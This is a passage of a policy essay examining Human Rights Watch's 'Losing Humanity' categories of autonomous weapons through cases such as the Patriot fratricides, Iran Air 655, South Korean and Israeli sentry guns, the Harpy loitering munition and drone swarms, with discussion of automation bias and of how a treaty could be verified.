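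The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance in January 2005. It blamed poor identification of friendly aircraft, weak communication between the batteries and the rest of the air defence network, and largely automatic operation in which crews had learned to trust the software. This suited a large missile attack, but Iraq launched few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Board estimated that the batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. Software that made a fatal mistake once in 500,000 observations would be expected to make two in a million.

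This is a problem for an exemption based on aiming at munitions, because the Patriot crews thought they were aiming at munitions. The problem is not equally serious for all four systems on Human Rights Watch's list. C-RAM's software has an easier task than the Patriot's, because a mortar shell is much smaller than a fighter and flies quite differently. But the sky over Iraq was an open environment in Sharkey's sense, and it would have been much closer to a structured one if it had contained only enemy missiles.

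The crews were also poorly placed to correct the software. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the Patriot for many years, found that the Army had grown so confident in the automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War that it reduced the training and experience of the people operating it. The officer who made the decision about the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. New rules after the shootdowns protected friendly pilots by putting a human back in the loop. Patriot crews needed specific authorisation from an Air Force controller before they could fire, a requirement that still applied when Bode and Watts wrote. Hawley thought the change took the Patriot "out of the fight", because a ballistic missile does not leave enough time to ask for authorisation.

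### Iran Air 655

"Losing Humanity" links the Phalanx to a much deadlier mistake, when the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The official investigation, Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), does not support that link. It reports that the ship used two long-range SM-2 missiles, not the Phalanx gun, and that its captain, Will Rogers, turned the firing key himself. The missiles hit the airliner about eight nautical miles from the ship.

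The Vincennes's Aegis combat system used radar and computers to track many targets and display them to the crew. Aegis did not identify types of aircraft, so the crew had to. A few minutes after the airliner left Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, the crew detected a brief signal that they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the aircraft was coming towards them without answering their warnings. Rogers had told his superiors that he intended to fire at 20 nautical miles, but he held off and decided to fire when the aircraft was about 10 nautical miles away.

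By the report's definitions, this was an in-the-loop weapon, and Rogers had a real decision to make. He knew about the possible threat for about four minutes, although General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation as head of US Central Command, judged that he really had less than a minute to decide. Even so, he had much longer than Singer's half second. But he lacked correct information. A crew member kept reporting that the aircraft was diving towards the ship, when the recorded data showed it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed the reports on without checking his screen. He later said he had trusted the people he worked with and had "no reason to doubt them".

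The first public account contained the same error. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The investigation found that it was climbing and inside the corridor.

The sensor data were accurate and the crew would have done better to believe them, so the case is not an example of automation bias. Medical specialists who examined it suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack overlook information that does not fit. The system was also partly at fault. Fogarty notes that the ship's large displays could not show altitude in real time, and Crowe recommended changes to make vital information easier to find. Bode and Watts, citing later studies, add that the system had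 automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked for the altitude under the old number would have been given that of a descending aircraft.

The nearby frigate Sides received much the same radar data, but its captain did not fire because the aircraft had not behaved like a fighter. A human in the loop could therefore have prevented the disaster. The case is still a warning about the 2012 report's in-the-loop category, because a commander with poor information can give the wrong command.

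In December 2024, the crew of another Aegis cruiser, the Gettysburg, mistook an American F/A-18 for an incoming missile and shot it down over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation, released a year later, faulted the captain's decision to fire, so here too a human had given the command.

### Do operators overrule the machine?

Bode and Watts draw a much broader conclusion from air defence. They argue that decades of automation have left operators with a minimal but impossibly complex role, and that armed forces have come to accept this as normal without discussing it. They say that exempting such systems from the debate on autonomous weapons sets a bad precedent for later systems. They want the law to require that operators understand how the system chooses targets and its weaknesses, know enough about the situation, and can question the machine's choice.

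These are sensible requirements, and they go well beyond an override button. The evidence for the broader conclusion is mixed, though. Besides the Vincennes and the Patriot, the study examines the Malaysian airliner that a Buk missile destroyed over Ukraine in 2014 and the Ukrainian one that an Iranian Tor-M1 destroyed near Tehran in 2020. All of these are failures, so they cannot show how often supervision works. It is also uncertain whether either launcher was in automatic mode. The Iranian operator reportedly mistook the airliner for a cruise missile. The software would probably not have made that mistake, because the two fly so differently, which suggests that a human chose the target. He had about ten seconds and could not reach his superiors for permission. This is good evidence that people decide badly when rushed and poorly informed, but weaker evidence that they fail to override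 machines.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested that question more directly in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task, with advice from either a human analyst or an artificial intelligence. People with the least experience of artificial intelligence were slightly inclined to distrust it, those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task also affected the answers, as did being told that the adviser had been extensively tested.

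The effect can be large. In an older experiment, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to point out an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, the students who had it followed the advice about two thirds of the time, even though the gauges were correct.

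Neither study tested trained air defence crews or people under fire. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that soldiers who know a system's weaknesses may do better than students, but stress and a six-second limit may make them do worse. Still, the findings fit Singer's remark that few C-RAM operators are willing to challenge what they see as the machine's better judgment. They also suggest that adding a few seconds to the countdown may not be enough, because many of the students in the cockpit followed the computer even though they had correct gauges to look at.

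For a gun like Mantis, the most useful human decision probably comes before a rocket arrives. An officer who knows that a friendly helicopter is due has minutes to take the guns out of automatic mode.

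## Border sentry guns that can switch between modes

After covering weapons that shoot at shells, "Losing Humanity" describes weapons that can shoot at people (pages 13 to 16). South Korea's SGR-1 and Israel's Sentry Tech are guns that watch a border, and Israel's Guardium is an uncrewed vehicle that patrols one. Human Rights Watch calls all three precursors, meaning they are not yet fully autonomous but could lead to weapons that are.

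Like Mantis, the two guns are stationary and defensive, but their targets are much harder to identify. According to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), robotic sentries recognise people mainly by heat and movement, so they cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. A radar can identify a mortar shell by its speed and path, but a farmer and an infiltrator give off similar heat and walk at about the same pace.

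### Can the SGR-1 fire by itself?

Samsung Techwin, then an arms subsidiary of Samsung, built the SGR-1, which most writers call the SGR-A1, for the border with North Korea. Its cameras and its heat and motion sensors can detect a person about two miles away by day and one mile at night, and it carries a light machine gun and a 40mm grenade launcher. When it finds someone, it alerts a command centre, where soldiers can speak to the person through the robot and decide whether to shoot. By this account, it is an in-the-loop weapon. A photo caption by Human Rights Watch (2012) also describes it that way, stating that the robot can fire "if a human grants the command".

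Agence France-Presse's *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2010) relayed a report that the South Korean army had installed a sentry robot at a guard post that June for 400 million won (about $330,000). Gizmodo's *South Korea’s DMZ Sentry Robot Is Licensed to Kill* (2010) added that a remote command centre controlled the robot's gun and grenade launcher.

However, IEEE Spectrum (2007), the magazine of a large association of engineers, had earlier reported that the robot also had an automatic mode in which it could make the decision itself. According to Sharkey, South Korea later withdrew its statements about that mode.

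*The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) sets out the evidence on both sides of whether the gun could decide to shoot on its own. Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, told the engineers' association in 2007 that the final decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green infers that the robot was able to make it. The word "should" is weak support for that inference, but IEEE Spectrum's statement about an automatic mode doesn't depend on it. He also cites a university study for the US Office of Naval Research, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and several news outlets. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had examined the gun, and some may only have repeated the 2007 article.

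Samsung denied more than once that the gun had an automatic mode. In 2007 the company insisted that a person had to engage a key before pressing the "fire" button, and in 2010 its spokesman Huh Kwang-hak said the robots "cannot automatically fire" at what they detect. TribLive's *Militaries' growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns* gives the same position, with a human in a remote bunker deciding whether to fire. Velez-Green gives these denials little weight because he thinks neither Samsung nor South Korea could have admitted to an automatic mode after the bad press about killer robots. He may be right, but Samsung would have issued the same denials if the gun had no such mode.

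Both sides could be telling the truth if an early prototype had the mode and Samsung removed it before 2010. South Korea withdrew its statements, which would fit that explanation but would fit an early mistake or embarrassment equally well. Later writers still disagree. SIPRI reports that the gun can only alert an operator, who then takes over, while TRENDS Research & Advisory, a think tank, uses it as an example of an on-the-loop weapon.

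The gun's location is also disputed. The guard post in the 2010 report was in the Demilitarised Zone, the buffer strip between the two Koreas. SIPRI says South Korea never deployed the gun there, because the 1953 armistice forbids weapons in the zone. It also lists the gun as retired by 2017, so outsiders may never learn what it could do.

### "At least in the initial phases"

Israel was more open about its aims. *Israel Wants Robotic Guns, Missiles To Guard Gaza Border* (Opall-Rome, 2007), an article in the trade newspaper Defense News, described a plan for "automated kill zones" along the 60-kilometre border with Gaza. The army already had a network of overlapping sensors there and was about to add weapons to it.

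The weapon was Sentry Tech, an in-the-loop system. Defense News reported that its guns receive targeting information from ground sensors and from crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Once someone has verified a target and authorised its destruction, an operator at a computer behind the front pushes a button to fire. The first plan was to mount heavy 0.5-calibre machine guns in pillboxes along the fence. Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* describes lighter 7.62mm guns on towers, which observers in a command centre activate, so this version is also in-the-loop.

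Human Rights Watch quotes an Israeli division commander who told Defense News that the army would have to keep a man in the loop "at least in the initial phases" of deployment. It reasonably takes this as a hint that the man might later be removed. Opall-Rome's Defense News article supports that reading. The eventual aim was a "closed-loop" system with no human intervention. Until the generals trusted the sensors and the young soldiers at the screens had enough training, a commanding officer would have to approve each shot.

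An army can decide for itself that it has met both conditions, and Sentry Tech would then change category even though its guns, sensors and cables stayed the same. As far as published accounts show, this had not happened ten years later, when SIPRI still described an operator who takes control after an alert and decides whether to fire.

The Guardium is harder to classify because its autonomy is mostly in driving. G-NIUS, a joint venture of two Israeli arms companies, built it to patrol the same border with cameras, including infrared ones, and it can carry lethal or non-lethal weapons. According to the company's brochure, it could follow a programmed route and also react on its own to unexpected events, within guidelines written for the site. The brochure mentions control terminals, which suggests that a human supervises, but it does not make clear who would decide to fire. The Guardium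 is only a surveillance vehicle if it reacts by stopping and filming an intruder, but it is at best an on-the-loop weapon if it reacts by shooting.

### One gun with three settings

A second South Korean gun removes the doubt about whether such modes exist. The company DODAAM completed the Super aEgis II in 2010 and, according to SIPRI, originally designed it to do everything by itself, from detecting a person to questioning them through a loudspeaker and firing. Its standard weapon is a 12.7mm machine gun, and it can reportedly lock on to a human-sized target three kilometres away in daylight. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM gave it three modes:

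- In the first, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to fire.
- In the second, the gun acts by itself and an operator can override it.
- In the third, nobody supervises it in real time.

The gun's three modes correspond to the three categories in "Losing Humanity". DODAAM told a journalist that every customer had chosen the first mode. Reported customers included Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which used the gun to guard air bases and other important sites.

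The 2012 report's definition classifies the gun by its most autonomous setting. By that definition, a fully autonomous weapon was already on sale two years before Human Rights Watch called for a preemptive ban on such weapons. The guns in Qatar would also be fully autonomous, even if their operators only ever used the first mode. If the gun were classified by its current setting instead, it would be an in-the-loop weapon in Qatar until somebody changed the setting.

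The gun can be classified by the setting in use or by its most autonomous setting, depending on the purpose. To decide whether a commander broke the law on a particular night, one needs to know which setting the gun was in. The most autonomous setting matters more when deciding whether a factory may build the gun, because the factory can't control which setting the buyer selects.

### When an army would switch

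The case for the more autonomous modes is strongest during an attack. Velez-Green argues that waves of attackers, or simultaneous intrusions at several points along the 250-kilometre zone, could overwhelm operators who have to approve each shot, and that a sniper may escape while the gun awaits approval. He thinks an on-the-loop SGR-A1 would therefore make an invasion less likely to succeed and so deter one. But the capability can deter only an enemy who believes it exists, and Samsung has repeatedly denied that the gun has it.

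The same operators would have to supervise the guns in on-the-loop mode. If six intrusions at once are too many for them to approve, they are probably also too many to check for mistakes, so the army would be switching modes just when the override protects people least. Velez-Green concedes that an operator probably could not foresee a wrong attack and might save only the later victims. If he is right, the gun comes close to counting as fully autonomous under the limited-supervision rule.

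His answer is to use such guns only where no civilians go. He describes the Demilitarised Zone as so heavily fortified that anyone within range is presumably a combatant, and says Samsung programmed the gun to treat every human there as an enemy. SIPRI reports a similar legal argument that firing without a human could be lawful where one can reasonably assume that no civilians are present and the use of force would be proportionate. Others think the gun's inability to recognise civilians rules out that mode everywhere.

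People do sometimes enter the zone. StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008) reports that after a year of tests, South Korea halted an earlier plan to replace some border guards with sensors and armed robots because the sensors failed to detect refugees and North Korean troops trying to cross. Refugees are civilians, and soldiers who are surrendering are no longer lawful targets. The SGR-A1 can reportedly recognise raised arms as surrender, but that would not protect people who cannot raise their arms, such as a woman carrying a child or a badly injured man.

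A shortage of soldiers also gives armies a reason to switch sentry guns to a more autonomous mode. SIPRI reports that each SGR-A1 needs at least an operator and a commander, or six people per gun over three shifts a day. (Velez-Green describes operators who watch several guns at once, which would take fewer people.) At six people per gun, the robot saves little labour, although the hope in 2007 was that such robots would let South Korea shorten military service. The need to save labour has grown since then. StrategyPage's *Korea* reports that the country's military has turned to artificial intelligence because falling birth rates have left it short of young soldiers. An army that wants its sentry guns to replace people has to give each operator more guns or let the guns decide more. Sentry Tech already allows the first, since one centre can reportedly control up to 15 stations.

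### Reviewing the parts

"Losing Humanity" proposes dealing with switchable modes before anyone builds them. It calls for early Article 36 reviews that would cover components as well as finished weapons. Under its proposed ban, DODAAM would commit a violation by building the third mode, even though every customer chose the first.

This answer works well for a mode that a company designs, tests and advertises, but less well for one that somebody adds later. A remote-controlled sentry gun already has sensors that find people, motors that aim the barrel and a circuit that fires when it receives a signal from the operator's button. To make the gun automatic, a programmer might only have to let the software send that signal. The other parts all have acceptable uses, so a reviewer who approved them one at a time could approve everything an out-of-the-loop gun needs except a few lines of code.

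Reviewers would do better to examine how the parts connect, especially whether the software that recognises people can also fire the gun. They would also have to repeat the review after each significant update. DODAAM was reportedly working on software to tell friend from foe by the features of a uniform, which could make a buyer more willing to let the gun fire without human approval, even though the gun itself would be the same.

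The great advantage of a national review is that the government's own lawyers and engineers can ask for the wiring diagrams and the code. But the state that wants the weapon also judges it, and its neighbours have to trust the result it reports.

### Could an inspector tell?

A sentry gun looks the same from outside in all three modes. The SALT II treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 but never brought into force, addressed a similar problem with bombers by requiring those equipped for long-range cruise missiles to have observable differences related to that task. Changing a sentry gun's mode through software produces no such differences.

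An inspector could test the gun by putting a heated dummy in front of it and telling the operator not to touch the controls. If the gun fires, it is not in the mode that requires a human command. If it doesn't fire, she has learned only how it was set at the time of the test. She could also ask for a log showing that a human command preceded every shot, but the army that keeps the log could alter it.

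Whether software could bypass the operator's key depends on the wiring, which Samsung's description leaves unclear. It says only that the operator must engage the key before pressing "fire". If the key physically completes the firing circuit, the software cannot fire the gun while the key is out. If the key only sends a message to the computer, a programmer can program the computer to ignore it. The experts in TribLive's article had this sort of weakness in mind when they suggested that an operator could hack into the robot and let it make its own lethal decisions. DODAAM's password sounds more like a message to the computer than a physical part of the firing circuit.

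Treaty negotiators could therefore require a physical switch in the firing circuit that only a human hand can close. An inspector could trace the wires without seeing any secret software, and tamper-evident seals, like those nuclear inspectors use, would show whether anyone had opened the circuit box since the last inspection. Inspectors could then verify that a gun needs a human command to fire, but not that the person giving the command has looked at the screen. An army at war could also break the seals and rewire the gun long before an inspector returned.

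Velez-Green also wants states to agree on ways to verify that they are using such weapons properly. He proposes that defensive robots stay in one place and have too short a range to reach far into a neighbour's territory. Both limits are much easier to check than a software setting, since anyone can see whether a gun is bolted to the ground. They restrict where the gun can kill without settling who decides to fire it.

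## The Harpy munition and two experimental combat aircraft

Israel's Harpy is a small propeller aircraft that carries a warhead and has a range of about 500 kilometres, so it has neither of the limits that Velez-Green proposed for border robots, a fixed position and a short range. Military writers call it a loitering munition, meaning it circles over an area until it finds a target and destroys itself in the attack. The Harpy attacks radars, especially those that direct anti-aircraft missiles.

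A crew on the ground programs the Harpy with a search area and the kinds of radar signal to look for, then launches it from a truck. It flies to the area and follows a search pattern. Its seeker only receives signals and doesn't send any out. When it picks up a matching signal, the Harpy dives on the source and explodes. If the radar goes silent during the dive, the Harpy can reportedly pull up and resume its search, so the enemy can stop the attack in a way that the Harpy's owners cannot.

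Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), which makes the Harpy, uses almost the same term for it as Human Rights Watch uses for the weapons it wants to ban. IAI's sales brochure, *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". The label proves little, because sellers choose such words to impress buyers. The brochure's list of functions is better evidence. It includes searching for, identifying, attacking and destroying enemy radars, which covers both acts in the 2012 report's definitions, selecting targets and delivering force.

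IAI also makes the Harop, a larger version with a camera. It can stay in the air for about six hours while an operator watches the video, chooses a fixed or moving target and sends the Harop into it. The operator can also call off the dive. Used this way, the Harop is an in-the-loop weapon.

### Who can call it back?

"Losing Humanity" says that humans "still retain control" over lethal force in all the precursors to fully autonomous weapons that it describes, including the Harpy. But the report's description of the Harpy mentions nobody who could override it after launch. Without such a person, the Harpy cannot be an on-the-loop weapon, and it is an in-the-loop weapon only if launching it counts as the command to attack.

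Human Rights Watch could not easily move the Harpy into its class of automatic weapons defense systems either, because the Harpy is not stationary, defensive or meant to destroy munitions. It flies deep into enemy territory to attack equipment that people operate, and the crew of a mobile radar may be a few metres from the antenna.

The claim about control can therefore be true only if humans exercise that control before launch. This view has some merit, because the crew has chosen the area and the type of target and can keep the Harpy away from places where it might do harm. Thurnher wanted commanders to set these limits in advance, and they suit the Harpy better than the aircraft above the road. Irrigation pipes may look like a rocket launcher, but they do not emit the signals of an air defence radar. Crootof writes that the Harpy only "sees" radars and so can target nothing else.

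On the other reading, nobody controls the attack in the relevant sense, because no human selects the particular radar. The crew doesn't know which radars the Harpy will find, how many there are or what is next to them. If a radar is outside a full hospital, somebody has to judge whether the attack would be proportionate, but the seeker receives no information about hospitals.

### An area or a target

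The 2012 report's definitions do not specify whether choosing a kind of target counts as selecting a target. The answer made little practical difference above the road, where an operator was watching, but it determines the Harpy's category.

Crootof explains the distinction with the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. In one mode, the owner puts it on a dirty spot and it cleans the area around it. In another, it estimates the size of the room and cleans the whole floor. She compares the first mode to a semi-autonomous weapon, whose operator has picked a specific target, and the second to an autonomous weapon, whose operator has in effect picked only a battlefield. By that comparison, the Harpy is an autonomous weapon.

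An out-of-the-loop weapon must work "without any human input or interaction", a phrase that makes sense only if it refers to input after launch. The Harpy gets none after launch, although people program it beforehand. Someone programs and launches every weapon, so if that were enough to keep a human in the loop, no weapon could be out of it, and Human Rights Watch would have proposed a ban on an empty category.

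A better objection is that ordinary guided missiles also find their own targets. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, trace these weapons back to the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War. It ran straight for 400 metres and then switched on two underwater microphones, which steered it towards the noise of a ship's propeller. The submarine's crew could not call it back, but they had found a ship before they fired, and the microphones only corrected their aim.

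Modern missiles can work in much the same way. A fighter pilot may fire at an aircraft too distant for the missile's seeker to detect. The missile flies to a point in the sky, switches on its seeker and attacks whatever fits its program. The pilot has to time and aim the shot so that only the intended aircraft will be in the seeker's view when it switches on.

Scharre and Horowitz contrast the Harpy with the American HARM, a missile that also homes in on radars. The HARM has a range of 90 kilometres and flies at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy has a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, so it can fly for at least 2.7 hours, 36 times as long. A pilot who fired a HARM without knowing of a particular radar would probably waste it. The Harpy has time to search for a radar, so its crew can launch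 it before they know of one.

On this account, a weapon's autonomy depends partly on how long it can fly. Scharre and Horowitz accept that the Harpy's seeker and software may be no more sophisticated than those of a guided missile. A HARM that could circle for half an hour would fall somewhere between the existing HARM and the Harpy, even with the same software. This makes it hard to draw a line between the two kinds of weapon, but flying time is still relevant because a crew knows much less about what will be in the target area in two and a half hours than about what will be there in four minutes.

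### Did fully autonomous weapons already exist?

In a press release, Human Rights Watch (2012) called fully autonomous weapons "future weapons". In April 2015, a publication from Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic still stated that such weapons did not yet exist and that only their precursors were in use (Common Dreams, 2015). Some opponents of a ban agreed. Crootof quotes Schmitt and Thurnher's statement that no such weapons "have even left the drawing board".

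Crootof thought both sides were wrong. Besides the Harpy, she lists the PMK-2, a sea mine in service with Russia and China. When a ship passes, the mine releases a torpedo, which pursues a target that no human has chosen. She is less sure about Britain's Brimstone missile, which compares radar reflections with a stored pattern until it finds a match. She considers it autonomous if the pattern fits a general type of vehicle, but not if the operator has programmed it to look for one specific target.

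Scharre and Horowitz reach a similar conclusion about the Harpy and the PMK-2 but treat them as isolated exceptions. They also think Human Rights Watch's definition is essentially the same as the common-sense one, a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself. If so, the Harpy was a fully autonomous weapon by Human Rights Watch's own definition. It was not the first, since the United States had a version of the Tomahawk missile in the 1980s that searched the sea for ships. The United States withdrew that version in the 1990s.

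Scharre and Horowitz start from the understanding that autonomous weapons, whatever they turn out to be, generally do not exist yet, and they reject definitions that would cover large numbers of existing weapons. This method keeps the debate on what is new, but it cannot settle whether autonomous weapons already exist, because it largely assumes that they do not.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, dated 21 November 2012, two days after "Losing Humanity", offers support for classing the Harpy with ordinary homing munitions. The directive defines a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that a human has selected. This class includes missiles that find their target after launch, provided that the crew's procedures make it likely that the seeker will encounter only the chosen targets. The Harpy's crew has selected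 a specific target group if "enemy radars in this valley" counts as one.

But that is a very loose reading of "specific". The physicist Mark Gubrud, whom Crootof quotes, objected that the directive puts no limit on how sophisticated such a munition may be, and called this "a loophole The Terminator could walk through". If naming a type of object and an area counts as selecting a target group, a crew could also select "armed men in this valley", and a robot that hunted them for a week would count as semi-autonomous.

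The British Ministry of Defence avoided the label differently, by reserving the word "autonomous" in 2011 for systems with a human level of understanding of their situation. It called anything that follows rules "automated", however complex the rules. The Harpy follows rules, so it would not count as autonomous. Neither would any weapon that an army is likely to buy soon, so Crootof concludes that Britain's stated policy against autonomous weapons had little practical effect.

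The case that out-of-the-loop weapons existed in 2012 is stronger than the case that they did not. The Harpy selects particular targets and attacks them without a supervisor. The ways of denying this either leave the category empty or open it to weapons that Human Rights Watch clearly meant to ban.

### What the Harpy does to a preemptive ban

If the Harpy is a fully autonomous weapon, the proposed ban would require Israel and the countries that Scharre and Horowitz list as its buyers (Turkey, South Korea, India and China) to scrap a weapon they had already paid for, so the ban would not be preemptive for them. Crootof thinks this makes an effective ban much less likely, because states do not willingly give up lawful weapons that do a job better than any alternative.

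She also argues that if armies already use some autonomous weapons lawfully, such weapons cannot be unlawful as a class. Part of her evidence is that few people had criticised the existing ones. This is weak, because critics may not have noticed them or may have lacked access to the facts. The Harpy's narrow choice of targets is better evidence. An army could use it against warships' radars far out at sea, with no civilians nearby, and even one lawful use refutes the claim that every use must be unlawful. But this example does not show that a machine could lawfully hunt people, because civilians do not identify themselves the way a radar does by transmitting.

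If the Harpy does not count as a fully autonomous weapon because its crew chose the area and the type of target, the ban is still preemptive but prohibits much less. Makers of later weapons, including robots that attack people, could claim the same exemption.

The ban would also fail if it were so broad that it counted every missile that finds its target after launch as an autonomous weapon. Scharre and Horowitz point out that autonomous weapons would then be about 70 years old and the debate "a lot of fuss for nothing". Such a ban could also increase harm to civilians, since guided weapons let an air force hit one building when it would once have bombed a city.

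Admitting that the Harpy met its definition would have been a better option for Human Rights Watch than any of these. It could then have argued for a ban that was preemptive for most of the class, particularly for weapons that target people, and states could have negotiated openly over whether to exempt weapons that attack only radars. The usual reasons for acting early would still have applied to weapons that nobody had built yet. But Human Rights Watch would have had to drop its statement that fully autonomous weapons "do not exist yet", and its campaign would have lost some of its simplicity.

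### Flying and attacking

"Losing Humanity" classifies the X-47B as an on-the-loop weapon. Northrop Grumman built this tailless jet for the US Navy to test whether an uncrewed aircraft could operate from a carrier. An operator started a mission with a few mouse clicks, then monitored the aircraft as it took off, flew a programmed route and landed by itself. The prototype had weapons bays but carried no weapons.

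Human Rights Watch chose the category for the X-47B because a human monitored its flight. This was a mistake by the organization's own definitions, which disregard flight and consider only how a weapon selects targets and delivers force. The X-47B did neither. If it had carried bombs that only an officer could release, it would have been an in-the-loop weapon.

Scharre and Horowitz argue that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless without naming the task. A toaster and a land mine both work without a human once someone has set them, and both use simple switches, but the tasks are very different. The weapons in the 2012 report also show that autonomy in flight, or in movement generally, tells one little about autonomy in attack:

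| Weapon | Who steers it | Who chooses the target |
|---|---|---|
| Predator | Its crew, by remote control | Its crew |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | The crew of the ship that carries it | Software |
| Harpy | Software | Software |
| X-47B | Software, with an operator monitoring | Nobody, since it was unarmed |

A regulator who confused autonomous movement with autonomous targeting would worry about the wrong machines. The Phalanx is fixed to its ship, yet it can shoot down an aircraft without human approval. Software that lands a jet on a carrier can crash the jet, but engineers can reduce that risk by testing it on the same task thousands of times. A mistake in choosing targets may kill a civilian in circumstances that nobody thought to test.

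The X-47B can still reasonably be called a precursor. A remotely flown drone soon gets into trouble if the enemy jams its radio link, so its owner gains little from letting it attack on its own. An aircraft that can keep flying without the link could still reach its target, and only the lack of a human command would then stop it from attacking. Autonomous flight does not make a weapon fully autonomous, but it gives commanders more reason to want weapons that can also attack without a human command.

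Britain's Taranis, an experimental stealth aircraft from BAE Systems, raises the same issue. Its makers called it autonomous, while the Ministry of Defence promised that trained crews on the ground would always control any such aircraft in service. These statements are compatible if the first is about flying and the second about attacking. They would also allow an on-the-loop Taranis, because a crew that can only override an attack might still count as controlling the aircraft.

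Neither aircraft went into service. The X-47B took off from and landed on the carrier George H. W. Bush in 2013 and refuelled in the air in 2015, after which the Navy retired it. The Navy kept autonomous flight in its successor, the MQ-25, but dropped the bombing role and made it a tanker for crewed fighters. Taranis first flew in Australia in 2013, and Britain ended the programme after further tests.

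### The last kilometre

The Harpy is older and cheaper than the two experimental aircraft, and it has lasted much longer. The OECD's *Palladyne AI and IAI Partner to Produce AI-Enabled Loitering Munitions* (2026) reports that the American company Palladyne AI agreed with IAI in June 2026 to make the Harpy, the Harop and the smaller Mini Harpy for the US military. The entry's summary, which the OECD labels as AI-generated, describes all three as able to identify and engage targets independently. That is misleading for a Harop under an operator's control, and it obscures the difference most important to a ban, which is whether a human controls the weapon's choice of target.

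IAI announced the Mini Harpy in February 2019. According to Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*, it combines the Harpy's ability to lock on to a radar with the Harop's camera and human operator. It is an in-the-loop weapon if it waits for the operator's approval after locking on. Otherwise it is at best on the loop, and the operator can stop it only while the radio link works. IAI started with a weapon that nobody could call back and later added an operator. This complicates the idea of a precursor, which suggests that each new weapon will need humans less.

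Pilots steer many small attack drones in Ukraine by video and mark a target on the screen. Software then flies the drone the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the link. In July 2025 the software company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits of this kind.

The software only steers the drone during this terminal guidance, which resembles autonomy in flight, but steering this drone is also how it attacks. Because the pilot has selected a particular tank, the drone is still an in-the-loop weapon by the 2012 report's definitions. The pilot can presumably turn it away until the link is lost, after which nobody can. At 100 kilometres an hour, the last kilometre takes 36 seconds, long enough for a civilian car to pull up beside the tank.

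The greater danger is that the software loses the tank behind some trees and locks on to a similar vehicle on the other side, which the pilot did not select. Designers could prevent this by making the drone abort whenever it loses the target that the pilot marked, though it would then miss some tanks. If they let it search for another target instead, it would work like a small Harpy, searching for vehicles to attack until its battery ran out.

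## Drone swarms under a single operator

A drone that looks for its own targets is harder to supervise when fifty others are doing the same. On page 19, "Losing Humanity" describes SWARMS (Scalable Swarms of Autonomous Robots and Mobile Sensors), an American military research project on aircraft that coordinate their flight while one person directs the group. The project's first purpose was to gather intelligence, but Human Rights Watch thought such swarms might later attack, for example by sending more aircraft at an air defence system than it could shoot down.

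The designers planned to keep a human on the loop, but Human Rights Watch warns that a swarm could be a "de facto" out-of-the-loop weapon because one operator could hardly oversee dozens or hundreds of aircraft effectively. This is its clearest use of the limited-supervision rule. It exempts C-RAM, whose operator may have only half a second, by calling the gun automatic, and it mentions nobody who could supervise the Harpy in flight. A swarm has an operator with a working override, and only the number of aircraft makes supervision too limited.

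### Two aircraft in Oregon

Human Rights Watch illustrates the idea with tests it dates to August 2012, in which one operator commanded a swarm using only a laptop and a military radio. Boeing announced the tests that month, but according to Boeing (2012), the flights took place over several days in June, and the swarm consisted of two ScanEagles, small uncrewed aircraft that a Boeing subsidiary makes. The operator, who had little flight training, connected to the aircraft, gave them tasks and received information from them without a ground control station.

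The purpose of the test was surveillance. Boeing's programme director hoped that troops in battle might one day get reconnaissance directly from the aircraft overhead, and the announcement mentions no weapons. The test may not have been part of the SWARMS project, since the announcement doesn't mention SWARMS and the swarm technology came from the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University.

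Boeing (2011) reported an earlier test in which three aircraft had searched an area of eastern Oregon together the previous July, generating their own waypoints (the points that mark out a route) and sending information to teams on the ground. The 2012 test was new in how little equipment the operator needed. One person can plausibly supervise two surveillance aircraft, so the 2012 test is not evidence that a swarm escapes supervision. Human Rights Watch's warning depends on what happens when the swarm grows.

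### What the experts told The Engineer

Human Rights Watch writes that effective oversight of so many aircraft seems implausible to many experts. It cites *Developing autonomous fighting machines*, a 2011 article in the British trade magazine The Engineer. The article quotes three people on the subject, but only Sharkey makes the claim outright. "One person can't pay attention to more than one robot", he told the magazine, so the robots would have to make more of the decisions. He expected operators to get snapshots and "the occasional chance of veto".

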